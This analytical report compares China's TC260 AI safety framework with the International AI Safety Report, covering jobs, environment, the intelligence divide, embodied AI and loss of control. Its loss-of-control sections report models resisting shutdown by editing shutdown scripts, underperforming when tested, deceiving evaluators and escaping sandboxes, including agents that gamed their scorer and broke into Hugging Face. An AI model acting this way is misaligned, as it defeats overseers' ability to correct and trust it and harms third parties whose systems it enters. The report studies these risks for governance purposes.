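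TC260 does not explain how AI would change views on having children. One possible route is through work, because people who doubt their future income often put off having children. The subject matters to a government with an ageing population, and Sheehan and Singer count ageing among the problems that AI could help China solve. AI may therefore help remedy the effects of low birth rates while also, in TC260's view, threatening traditional attitudes to having children.

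| Item in Framework 1.0 | Closest matter in the Report | Class in the Report | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and the intelligence divide | 2025: bias | Malfunctions | Overlapping | Unequal treatment is common to both; TC260 adds deliberate profiling |
| | 2025: global AI R&D divide | Systemic | Overlapping, doubtful | Both concern unequal access to AI; if "regions" means parts of one country, there is no match |
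| Traditional social order | 2025 and 2026: labour markets | Systemic | Overlapping | Employment is common to both; TC260 adds fertility, education and social stability |

TC260's measures address only some of the risks under this heading. It starts with filtering training data and checking outputs during design and training, which helps against biased outputs. These steps would not stop an insurer that wants to treat groups differently, and they do nothing for a typist who loses her job to transcription software. She needs retraining or unemployment insurance, which a software developer cannot provide.

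### The derivative class in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 put these effects in a class of their own. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes several of its passages, and Sheehan and Singer and SESEC describe others. Apart from loss of control, the class covers these subjects:

- Employment: capital, technology and data become more important in the economy, labour loses value, and demand for traditional labour falls markedly.
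- Resources: disorderly construction of computing infrastructure uses up electricity, land and water faster and makes low-carbon development harder.
- Learning: people who rely on AI tools may lose the ability to study, do research and create independently.
- Research ethics: biological information becomes easier to obtain, which raises ethical problems in fields such as biology and genetics.
- Emotional dependence: products that imitate human interaction may lead users to depend on them, which then shapes the users' behaviour.
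- Discrimination: AI amplifies existing bias.
- Social order: TC260 repeats the argument of 1.0 almost unchanged.

Version 2.0 of the framework covers employment twice, once as falling demand for labour and once as a change in people's views of work. It also has a clear place for emotional attachment to companion chatbots, which version 1.0 lacked.

TC260 also moved ethical concerns under a broader heading. In 1.0, "ethical" was the broad term, and the social order came under it. In SESEC's summary of 2.0, ethical concerns are one part of the derivative class, alongside job replacement and pressure on resources. Geopolitechs incorrectly describes 1.0 as already having a derivative class.

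Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thinks the new class extends safety governance beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to include social structures, scientific activity and the long-term survival of humanity.

Version 3.0 of TC260's framework keeps derivative risks as a class, with separate sections on the risks and on measures against them. The English text covers these risks in about three pages, compared with six for inherent risks and ten for application risks. OhmyNews lists the intelligence divide, constraints on carbon neutrality and the destruction of cultural diversity among the risks in 3.0. The loss of cultural diversity is probably a derivative risk, because TC260's definition of that class includes culture. Jiang and SESEC do not mention cultural diversity in their accounts of 2.0.

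The boundary between derivative and application risks is not fixed. Version 2.0 of the framework classed emotional dependence on products that imitate people as a derivative risk. In version 3.0, TC260 lists emotional dependence on robots as an application risk, under embodied AI.

### The Report's systemic class, from six topics to two

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists six systemic topics. The 2026 edition keeps only one of them, labour markets, and adds a section on human autonomy.

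Bengio and colleagues narrowed the edition to emerging risks both to leave broader concerns to other assessments and because a rigorous review of the evidence is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high. They base the distinction between frontier risks and broader effects on the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023. It names misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks, and treats human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader effects.

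That division explains some omissions better than others. Bias and privacy are clearly among the broader effects. Bengio and colleagues include the environment in neither group when they summarise the declaration, but they mention it in their note on the narrower scope. They do not mention the research divide or market concentration in that note, but they introduce its list with "such as", so it may not be complete.

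Labour markets are not among the frontier risks that Bengio and colleagues take from the declaration either, yet they stayed, probably because the effect on jobs depends on how capable AI becomes. Energy use also depends on capability, so the environment could have stayed for the same reason. In a late note to the 2025 edition, Bengio discussed test results for OpenAI's o3 model, which did much better when it could use more computing power on each problem. He considered the results relevant to labour markets, loss of control and energy use.

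Other dropped subjects besides bias, privacy and copyright also appear elsewhere in the 2026 edition. Energy appears as a possible limit on AI progress, and global inequality appears in figures on adoption. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, but the subject does not appear in any of the edition's headings.

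### Which matches survive

The table codes each subject separately for each edition of the Report, so "unmatched" means that the edition has no section on that subject.

| Subject in the Framework | First version | Report, 2025 edition | Report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.0 | Overlapping: labour market risks | Overlapping: labour market impacts |
| Traditional social order | 1.0 | Overlapping, through employment | Overlapping, through employment |
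| Discrimination | 1.0 | Overlapping: bias | Unmatched |
| Intelligence divide | 1.0 | Overlapping, doubtful: global AI R&D divide | Unmatched |
| Resources and emissions | 2.0 | Overlapping: environment | Unmatched |
| Independent learning and creativity | 2.0 | Unmatched | Overlapping: human autonomy |
| Emotional dependence | 2.0 | Unmatched | Overlapping: human autonomy |
| Research ethics | 2.0 | Unmatched | Unmatched |

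Five of the eight subjects match a section of the 2025 edition, and four match a section of the 2026 edition. Discrimination, the divide and the environment match only the 2025 edition. Learning and emotional dependence match only the 2026 edition, because of its new section on autonomy. Employment matches both editions, and so does the item on social order, but only because it includes employment.

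TC260 widened its list of social effects while Bengio and colleagues shortened theirs, but the two documents moved closer on how AI affects individual users' thinking and attachments. Version 2.0 of the Framework and the Report's section on autonomy appeared within six months of each other, so both may have responded to the spread of chatbots and AI companions.

### Employment

In the passage Jiang quotes, TC260 states that AI is already restructuring the economic order and has markedly reduced demand for traditional labour. Wang Lihong, of the Cyberspace Administration's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, also told a press conference that this demand was declining, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Neither account gives a figure.

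The Report's evidence is more mixed. heise online's German summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that research is divided on how far the effects will go. Early signs suggest that total employment may not fall, but that demand for entry-level workers in creative occupations is already declining.

Both statements could describe an advertising agency that used to hire two junior copywriters every year and now hires none because its senior writers draft with AI. Nobody has lost a job, and the agency's headcount may stay level for some time. The people affected are graduates who never receive an offer, and they may find other work. The change would not show up in total employment, but vacancies for junior writers would fall sharply. Even then, the agency might have stopped hiring because it had lost a client. Economists therefore need to compare occupations that use AI heavily with similar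 ones that do not, and they can still disagree about which occupations are similar.

The difference in scope also matters here, since TC260's "traditional labour" could include warehouse staff whose employer buys robots. Evidence about creative occupations and general-purpose AI does not test a claim about such workers. TC260 does not define "traditional", and if the word covers every existing occupation, the claim goes well beyond the Report's evidence.

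TC260 also claims that the share of income going to capital, technology and data rises while labour's share falls. A translator could then keep her job but earn less, because her clients now pay her only to correct machine drafts. Job counts would miss this loss, so researchers would need data on wages and on labour's share of national income to test the claim.

TC260's 2024 Framework mainly addressed how changes in work might affect social stability. The 2025 version comes closer to the Report's question because it addresses demand for workers, but it omits the disagreement among researchers that the Report describes. A ministry that read only the Framework might start retraining programmes earlier, but would not learn from it which workers to retrain. On the Report's evidence, one group to consider would be junior creative staff, who are not an obvious example of traditional labour.

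### Energy and the environment

TC260's concern with resources is partly about poor planning. The phrase "disorderly construction" implies that better coordination would reduce the damage, for instance by preventing neighbouring cities from building data centres that stand half empty. The phrase applies less well to a data centre that runs at full capacity and takes water from a river that farmers also depend on, but TC260 also refers to the balance between resource supply and demand, so the item would cover both cases.

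Environmental risk is one of the clearer matches with the derivative class, because the 2025 edition of the Report has a section on it. That edition, written by scientists from many countries, came out before TC260 added the subject in version 2.0 of the Framework. OhmyNews includes carbon neutrality among the subjects that Chinese standards writers name and American documents lack, but that contrast is only with the United States.

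In their 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues mention energy when they discuss how fast AI may improve by 2030. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and an energy shortage is one of the things that could slow progress. A new power station would help remove that obstacle, but under TC260's item it might also add to emissions and the strain on resources. Of the two documents, only TC260's lists energy use as a risk.

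### The divide between countries

A country can lag behind others in using AI, developing it, or influencing its rules. For example, a small country where most office workers use a foreign chatbot every day has almost no gap in use, but it may have no laboratory that could train such a model and no seat in the negotiations where governments set standards.

The 2025 edition's section concerns research and development, while TC260's "intelligence divide" is vague enough to cover both development and use, so the match is doubtful. The 2026 edition has no section on either, but Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They present these figures among the main developments since the previous edition, not as a risk. Vaishnaw comes closer to TC260 in his foreword,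 where he ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

Chinese officials connect the divide with diplomacy. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, told CCTV that China attaches importance to helping Global South countries build AI capacity, according to 央广网. Wang Lihong spoke of a widening "governance gap" and blamed countries that use export controls and their advantage in training data to promote their own values. Wang presents the divide as a dispute about power between states, while the item in 1.0 predicts a wider divide without blaming anybody.

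A donor could narrow the gap in AI use within months by providing cheap access to an existing model, though this might make the recipient more dependent on the supplier. Training researchers and building data centres would narrow the gap in AI development, but slowly and at much greater cost.

### Values at stake and breadth of cause

An ethical risk is defined by the value it threatens, such as equal treatment, however few people it affects, while a systemic risk is defined by the breadth of its cause, whatever value it threatens. A landlord who uses a chatbot to turn away applicants with foreign names does something unethical, but one landlord is not a systemic risk. If a thousand hospitals depend on the same model and it stops working for a day, the risk is systemic, even if nobody has broken an ethical norm.

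Many of the worst cases are both ethical and systemic, and the phrase "systematical and structural" in Framework 1.0's ethical item on discrimination shows that TC260 had broad effects in mind. But the two categories don't overlap consistently enough to be treated as equivalent. For example, the 2025 edition of the Report lists bias under malfunctions rather than systemic risks.

By contrast, an effect is "derivative" if it follows from the technology and its use. In the principles of 3.0, TC260 pairs the Chinese word with 扩散, "spreading", which brings it closer in meaning to "systemic". But one person's attachment to a chatbot can also be a derivative effect, even if few others share it.

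Officials do not always keep to the distinction. Wang Lihong named five challenges, the fourth of which was "misuse and malicious use". Global Times reports the remarks on jobs and research ethics between the third challenge, AI agents, and the fifth, technological hegemony. They therefore seem to belong to misuse, although an employer who replaces staff with software has not misused it.

TC260 accounts for breadth mostly through a separate system of grades. Since version 2.0 it has graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Scale can therefore raise the grade of a risk in any class. For example, the risk from a model that marks down women's job applications might be graded fairly low if a single company uses it. The grade should rise if most large employers adopt the model, but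 the risk stays in the same class.

The Report does not grade risks this way. Its 2025 edition classifies a hiring model biased against women as a malfunction whether one company uses it or a thousand do, although a woman it rejects may have nowhere else to apply if a thousand companies use it.

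## Where each scheme places loss of control

The last of the 26 items in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* 1.0 (2024) concerns AI that escapes human control. The framework lists it under ethical risks, after discrimination and the social order, and the item's title places it "in the future". TC260 lists five things such an AI might do: acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, and try to take control from people.

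Both editions of the Report also have a section on loss of control, but they class it as a malfunction, alongside unreliable chatbots. The Framework groups it with the unequal treatment of social groups.

### From one ethical item to three entries

In 2025 TC260 moved loss of control into the derivative class, probably still among the ethical concerns there. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the new wording, in which AI might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Apart from the leap, the scenario is the same as in version 1.0. The cause is still AI's own future development, not anything a particular developer has done wrong.

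In version 3.0 TC260 deals with the subject in at least three places:

- Inherent risks, under models: behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safety protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions.
- Application risks, under effects on cybersecurity: autonomous attacks. An agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack by itself and breaks into an information system. In serious cases the result could be a large security incident without warning.
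- Derivative risks: escape from human control, which the opening of the risk chapter mentions as an extreme possibility.

TC260 added a box of cases, which it attributes to industry reports, to the entry on models. In some cases, models refused an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. In others, models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better assessment. Models also broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 names no model or company, so a reader cannot check the cases from the box alone.

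A second box, on autonomous attacks, describes how faulty reasoning can become an attack. Developers and users give agents network access and let them run programs and handle files. If the limits on the model, the isolation of the test environment and the live monitoring are all too weak, an agent's bad inference can lead directly to real actions.

TC260 has therefore reclassified part of the 2024 scenario. That scenario presented acquiring outside resources as something a future AI might do, and TC260 now lists it as a weakness of existing models. The two entries with boxes neither mention self-awareness nor depend on it.

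### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for an extreme outcome. By their definition, as summarised in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026), a system has escaped people's effective control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The risk depends on what the system can do, whether it tends to act against people's wishes, and whether its environment lets it have an effect. An assistant that only answers questions can do less damage than one that operates accounts, even if both run on the same model. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the full set of capabilities needed for loss of control. Developers have released stronger models since, so that judgement may need revising.

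The usual Chinese term, 失控 (*shikong*), is looser. Li Qiang, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law and wrote the Tsinghua glossary, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. Under his proposed definition, *shikong* occurs when a thing fails to run according to its rules or people's intentions, or when people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

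These senses do not always apply together. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn into a shop is *shikong* in the sense of misbehaving, even if a shop assistant can switch it off at once. A trading program that follows its instructions exactly, but too fast for anyone to check or interrupt, is *shikong* in the sense that people cannot manage it. Either case would be loss of control in the Report's sense only if people could hardly regain control.

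TC260 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for several things. In 1.0 it appears among the ordinary failures of systems in traffic or finance. In 2.0, TC260 also applies it to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that reaches terrorists through AI, a case in which the AI may work perfectly. In 3.0 it covers a single robot's failure spreading through a group, and the misbehaviour of agents. The opening of the risk chapter in 3.0 describes the derivative risk with a different phrase, 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control"), which is closer to the Report's meaning. Counting how often *shikong* appears would therefore exaggerate how much attention TC260 gives to loss of control in the Report's sense.

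Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions, including some from aviation and nuclear safety, and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. If these terms are read in their ordinary sense, *shikong* can cover all three, while the Report's definition covers only the strict grade and perhaps the worst bounded cases.

| Item | Version and class | Closest section in the Report | Code | Reason |
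|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 1.0, application | 2025 and 2026: loss of control | Contained, doubtful | An AI that seizes control is one route to the outcome in the Report |
| Behaviour that departs from expectations | 3.0, inherent | 2026: loss of control | Overlapping | Acting against people's wishes is common to both; TC260 includes cases that people can easily stop |
| Autonomous attacks | 3.0, application | 2026: loss of control; cyberattacks | Overlapping, doubtful | The harm is a cyberattack, but no person intends it |
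| Escape from human control | 3.0, derivative | 2026: loss of control | Equal, doubtful | Both concern the outcome; TC260's opening gives only a phrase to compare |

The code for the 1.0 item depends on whether self-awareness counts as a harm in itself. The comparison is based on the harm, here a contest for control, which falls within the Report's section. If TC260 regards self-awareness as a harm too, the code should be "overlapping", because the Report's definition does not involve consciousness.

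### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to isolate them. When the agents met problems they could not solve, they exchanged information through an unapproved channel and looked together for ways to deceive or alter the program that scored them. This led to an attack in which some agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They obtained some internal credentials and read some private data, according to Zheng Youde (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

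Lianhe Zaobao reports that this account of how the attack began comes from METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities and risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, whose staff investigated the incident. China Review News's *AI接連"越界" 失控風險引發科技業警覺* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents escaped the test environment and coordinated the attack.

| Document | Heading | Fit | Cause that the heading suggests | Who would have to act |
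|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Application: abuse for cyberattacks | Partial | A person who turns AI on a target | The abuser, or a provider who could block him |
| | Application: uncontrollable AI | Partial | AI that wants power | Nobody in particular yet |
| Framework 2.0 | Derivative: escape from human control | Partial | A sudden leap in intelligence | Governments and researchers who prepare for it |
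| Framework 3.0 | Inherent: departure from expectations | Close | A model that breaks rules to reach a goal | The developer |
| | Application: autonomous attacks | Close | Weak limits, isolation or monitoring | Whoever runs the agent |
| | Derivative: escape from human control | Poor | AI beyond anyone's control | Governments, with the industry |
| The Report, both editions | Malfunctions | Close | A system that acts as nobody intended | Mainly the developer |

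The last two columns are inferences from the headings and the text beneath them, since TC260 does not assign blame item by item.

The incident does not fit well under any item in Version 1.0. The item on cyberattacks assumes that somebody uses AI to attack, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. The item on uncontrollable AI fits only in that the agents took outside resources, and the investigators' findings can be explained without any wish to rule people. Version 2.0 fits no better because it describes a sudden leap in intelligence, while the agents needed only a score to improve and a way out.

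The incident fits two entries in version 3.0 almost exactly, and one of the cases in the first box may well be the incident itself. TC260 published version 3.0 two months after the incident, but it is hard to be certain because other companies had similar incidents this year.

Under the Report, the Hugging Face incident is a malfunction, because nobody intended harm, but it is less clear which section it belongs in. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, cites the case in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现* (2026) as an example of how a model without malice can do damage in order to complete a task. OpenAI later isolated the models, so people regained control, and the incident falls short of the definition of loss of control. It is also very different from ordinary unreliability, such as a wrong answer about a drug. It fits best in the section on loss of control, as evidence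 about the conditions for it, because the agents showed a tendency to act against people's wishes and their environment let them reach a real company.

Zhang also says that such agents may break their limits and become *shikong*, while the other Lianhe Zaobao article argues that one intrusion does not amount to *shikong*. Zhang uses the word to mean misbehaviour and the other article follows the Report's definition, so they do not really disagree about the facts.

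The two entries in 3.0 suggest different fixes. OpenAI should train the model not to treat a high score as worth a break-in if the fault is in the model, or improve isolation and monitoring if the fault is in how people ran it. OpenAI trained the agents and ran the test, so it had to do both. It paused part of its training and strengthened isolation and monitoring, though METR did not assess whether these measures work.

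The distinction would matter more if a bank built its own agent on a downloaded open-weight model, because the developer would then be responsible for the model's tendencies and the bank for the agent's access. This could happen in practice with Chinese models too. Researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got past the sandbox (an isolated test environment) of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

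Li's glossary suggests another way to think about responsibility, borrowed from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the acts in question. By analogy, OpenAI had overall control of its agents, since it trained them, equipped them and set their task, but not effective control of the break-in, which nobody ordered. A lawyer who accepted the analogy could hold OpenAI responsible only under the overall control test.

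An earlier incident is harder to classify. In May, China Review News also reports, Google's Gemini model accidentally got internet access during a security test and entered the systems of three companies. According to Google, the model mistook the companies' websites for part of the test and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. If so, it crossed the limits of its task by mistake. The closest entry in 3.0 would then be the one on agents that misread what people want, and under the Report it would be an ordinary reliability failure. The break-ins look much the same to the victims either way, so the classification depends on how the model interpreted the situation, and the only evidence of that is Google's own account.

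### Goal, capability and environment

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI examined the July incident in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. The agent broke out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating, according to *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. The panel attributes such behaviour to the goal a system pursues, its capability and its environment.

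The Report also includes capability and environment as conditions. The remaining condition differs slightly: the Report uses a system's tendency to act against people's wishes, while the panel uses its goal. The July agents show why this matters. Their assigned goal, to do well in a test, was harmless, but the way they pursued it caused harm, so a safety reviewer who checked only the assigned goal would have approved the test.

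Framework 3.0 places the panel's three factors under different headings. The goal, and what a model will do to reach it, falls under the entry on models in the inherent risk class. The environment, including network access and isolation, appears mainly in the box on autonomous attacks in the application class. Capability appears in both places and in the preface, where TC260 warns that models have begun to improve themselves and that people may fail to foresee or direct the pace of change. The Report covers all three factors in a single section.

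This suggests that TC260 and Bengio and colleagues describe much the same mechanism but use the term "loss of control" differently. Both describe capable systems that pursue a goal in ways people did not want, in settings that let them do it. TC260 counts each occurrence as a risk in its own right, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as a step towards a much worse outcome.

### Did the ethical heading make the risk look remote?

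One criticism of Framework 1.0 is that placing loss of control under ethics made it easy to overlook. An engineer looking for flaws in a model would read the section on inherent risks and might never reach the last item under ethics. There it appears alongside discrimination and changing views on having children, which suggests a subject for philosophers or social scientists. The first measure listed under the heading, filtering training data, would do little to stop an agent from acquiring outside resources.

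The item's content supports the criticism more than its heading does. TC260 listed self-awareness among the dangers, so a reader who thinks machines will never be conscious could dismiss the whole item. The July agents took outside resources, which can be explained without settling whether they were conscious. According to China Review News, people mostly associated AI escaping control with science-fiction films and theory until this year, and the 1.0 item would have done little to change that.

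A heading identifies a kind of risk, not its seriousness. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control in the same class as chatbot errors, and hardly anyone concludes that they think it trivial. TC260's changes in 2025 also support this view. It left the risk in a class for wider effects but added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's opening principles. In China Daily (2025), the researcher Wang Yingchun called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to Reuters, an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected the principle with threats to human survival.

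The reply is right about seriousness, but the criticism is mostly about timing. A very serious danger can still look as if it needs no action this year. The title of the 1.0 item contained the words "in the future", and the 2.0 text kept them after the item left the application class. TC260 also hedged in the Chinese text of 2.0 with 不排除, "cannot be ruled out", so the new heading did not make the risk look any closer.

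The evidence in 3.0 brought it closer. Zheng Youde distinguishes what has already happened, such as a model leaving its test environment, from what people must still judge, such as whether it could happen again in ordinary use and how far the damage could spread. The two entries with boxes describe events that have happened, and a developer can test for them before release. Whether AI could escape human control is still a judgement about the future, and TC260 keeps that risk among the derivative risks.

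Because of this split, a company that reads only the entry on models will learn that its product might cheat in a test, and may treat this as a fault to repair before the next release. It would also have to read the derivative risks to learn why a model that hides its abilities or refuses to shut down could be much more dangerous than one that gets answers wrong.

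## Risks that only one scheme names

Both schemes include loss of control, but in different places. Two items in Framework 1.0, one on supply chains and one on content, have not yet been coded. Each contains something that the International AI Safety Report omits, and the Report also includes risks that the Framework omits.

### Export controls as an inherent risk

The last inherent risk in version 1.0 is supply-chain security. TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use "unilateral coercive measures", such as technology barriers and export restrictions, to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Developers could then lose access to chips, software and tools. TC260 names no country, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Version 3.0 adds services to the list of what developers could lose, which would cover a foreign cloud provider that cuts off Chinese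 customers.

The item fits its class badly, because a chip that a company is not allowed to buy may have no defect. It fits better if dependence on a few foreign suppliers counts as a weakness. Even so, the matching measure in 1.0 mostly addresses defects. TC260 tells developers to consider the security of their supply chain, track flaws in hardware and software, and repair them promptly, which does not help a company that cannot get the chips it needs.

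Neither edition of the Report has a section on the risk TC260 names, that a country will be cut off from chips. The 2025 section on the global research divide comes closest, since a country without chips will fall behind in research. But a country can also fall behind because it is poor, without anyone cutting off its supply, so TC260's item is coded "unmatched".

An American official might describe the same export rule as a safety measure that keeps computing power away from a rival's military. Listing it as a risk takes a side, which would be awkward for an international review that recommends no specific policies. TC260 does not object to export controls in general, since it tells providers to comply with them.

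OhmyNews considers this the most notable clause in version 3.0 and concludes that China counts American technology controls among the risks of AI. The outlet also reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

### Information, content and ideology

In its item on information and content safety, TC260 says AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and "infringement issues". These threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security. It adds that a model without robust safety mechanisms may answer a harmful request with illegal or damaging information.

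Most of these Framework risks have a counterpart in the Report. The 2026 edition covers false content under criminal activity and under influence and manipulation, and its chapter on risk management discusses safeguards against harmful requests. The 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy and copyright. The Report has no section on national security, but it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, which affect national security.

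The Framework's ideological security risk has no counterpart in the International AI Safety Report. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the main arguments against one-party rule, and it summarises them accurately. This fits none of the Report's categories, because nobody has used AI to cause harm, the system has not malfunctioned, and one accurate answer is not a systemic effect. A Chinese regulator could still treat the answer as a threat to ideological security. Such a risk is hard for a scientific review to assess, partly because researchers would have to agree that changing the student's mind was a harm before an experiment measuring that change could count as evidence of one.

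The code is "overlapping". The table gives it together with the codes for the four items on embodied AI in version 3.0.

| Item | Closest matter in the Report | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework 1.0** | | | |
| Supply-chain security | None | Unmatched | No section covers a state that cuts off supplies |
| Information and content safety | 2026: AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation. 2025: bias; privacy; copyright | Overlapping | False content and leaks are common to both; TC260 adds ideological security |
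| **Framework 3.0, embodied AI** | | | |
| Sensing | 2026: reliability | Overlapping | Both cover failure in changed surroundings; TC260 adds jammed sensors and false signals |
| Physical action | 2026: reliability | Overlapping | Wrong decisions are common to both; TC260 adds hardware faults |
| Contact with people | 2026: human autonomy | Overlapping | Emotional dependence is common to both; TC260 adds bodily contact and unclear liability |
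| Groups of machines | 2026: reliability | Overlapping, doubtful | Both cover errors that spread, but the Report's examples are software agents |

### Robots and the limit to general-purpose AI

All four items under the Framework's heading on embodied AI have a match in the Report, although the Report has no heading on robots.

A care robot that lifts patients out of bed could have all four of the problems TC260 describes. Sudden sunlight could blind its camera and make it misjudge where the bed ends. It could wrongly decide that a patient is ready to be lifted, and hurt him. Over months, he could come to depend on it emotionally, perhaps because its designers gave it a friendly face and voice. In a ward with twenty such robots, a fault in one could spread through the protocol that coordinates them and stop them all.

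TC260 lists four causes of risk from physical action: hallucinated decisions by the underlying model, recognition errors, flaws in the control algorithm, and hardware faults. If a general-purpose model controls the robot, the International AI Safety Report's account of reliability applies to many of these failures, including those caused by a change in lighting. The Report covers the hallucinations and may cover the recognition errors, but it usually does not cover control flaws or hardware faults, and it would not apply to a broken motor. It also does not cover older factory arms that repeat a programmed movement.

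*汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, makes a similar division from a legal perspective. It argues that biased models, hallucinations, agents that exceed their authority, and users who misunderstand what a machine is are not specific to robots, but that a robot turns a model's judgement into action more directly. A chatbot's wrong instruction may only need correcting, but the same instruction can injure somebody if the system controls a mechanical arm. Han Kun recommends limits on a robot's space, speed and force that do not depend on the model, because nobody can eliminate the model's errors.

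The Report covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out the hardware, the sensors and the simpler machines. It also has no heading for robots that do run on general-purpose models, because it groups risks by the type of failure. A robot that drops a patient and a model that gives a wrong dose both count as unreliable.

Chinese institutions do not all sort robot risks as TC260 does. A Chinese report on the ethics of embodied AI, summarised in *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (2026), names six areas of risk:

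- interference with human autonomy, social relations and people's rights to development;
- physical injury and danger to public safety;
- breaches of privacy and misuse of personal data;
- bias, discrimination and exclusion from services;
- confusion about what the machine is, and too much faith in its abilities;
- unclear responsibility after incidents that are hard to trace.

This is a list of harms, and autonomy, privacy and bias have each been a section heading in at least one edition of the Report. Like TC260, the ethics report grades risks on five levels, but it does so by the severity of the consequences.

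### What the Report names and the Framework does not

Showing that a subject is missing from the Framework is harder, because TC260's items are short and broadly worded. Sexual images made without consent, market concentration and gaps in evaluation are good candidates from the Report, and Version 1.0 has no item on any of them. For 3.0, the claims below cover the inherent class and the headings on agents and embodied AI. They are weaker for the rest of 3.0 and for 2.0, because there they rest on published summaries, which could easily leave out a single item.

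The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers sexual images made without consent under "AI-generated content and criminal activity". In version 1.0 of China's framework, only the item on content safety, which mentions privacy and infringement, could apply to a boy who uses an app to make a nude picture of a classmate. Infringement could include violating the girl's rights over her own image, which Chinese civil law protects. TC260's wording could therefore cover the picture, but an engineer who read the item would not learn that this abuse exists or whom it hurts.

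The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers market concentration and single points of failure in the same section. TC260's item on model reuse partly matches single points of failure, but version 1.0 of its framework has no equivalent for a market dominated by a few companies. Version 3.0 mentions "technology monopoly" (技术垄断), but as a means by which certain countries cut off supplies. That item would not cover a Chinese hospital with only one domestic supplier, even if the supplier doubled its prices.

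Tests before release may fail to predict how a model behaves in use. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers these gaps in evaluation under risk management, not among its eight risk topics. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework does not mention them. Version 3.0 covers part of the problem in its entries on models that deceive evaluators and on the safety mechanisms of closed models. But a model that does not deceive evaluators can still pass a test that measures the wrong thing, and TC260's entry on models does not mention this.

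Automation bias may be another risk that only one scheme names. Version 1.0 has no item on people trusting a wrong output because a machine produced it, although the Chinese ethics report on robots mentions the similar problem of too much faith in a machine's abilities.

### Military use and political power

Neither document has a heading on military use of AI. TC260's item on dual-use technology does not cover an army that uses AI to choose targets for missiles it already has. Version 3.0 mentions "unmanned clusters" under groups of machines, but lists them beside smart warehouses and production lines.

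An officer might approve five hundred targets a day from a list drawn up by an AI system, with a few seconds for each. If the system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the Report's reliability section covers the error, and its discussion of automation bias explains why the officer let it through. If every target is correct, the case would fit the literal definition of malicious use, since somebody intends harm and uses AI to cause it, but none of the topics in that class is about states at war.

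TC260 probably omits military AI because it is a civilian standards body. A plausible reason for the Report's omission is that armed forces use many specialised systems and publish little about them, so there would be little evidence to assess.

Concentration of political power is also missing as a heading. A government that wants to jail its critics needs police officers, clerks and judges, some of whom may refuse. If AI could read everyone's messages, draft charges and do much of the officials' work, fewer people would be able to refuse. Version 1.0 touches on this risk when it warns against profiling people and treating them differently. The Report comes closer in its 2026 box on secret tampering with models and in the Indian minister's foreword, but neither passage develops it as a separate risk.

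TC260 works under a government regulator, so it has an obvious reason not to raise this risk. Government involvement is a weaker explanation for the Report's omission, because its writers control the text. The Report covers only emerging risks with reviewable evidence, which may explain more.

### Chen Yixin's list

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0, an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, appeared in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. The Cyberspace Administration manages the magazine, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). It also guides TC260's work on the Framework, but the two texts list different risks.

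| Chen's risk | Closest item in Framework 1.0 | Closest matter in the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Content safety; cognitive warfare | 2026: influence and manipulation |
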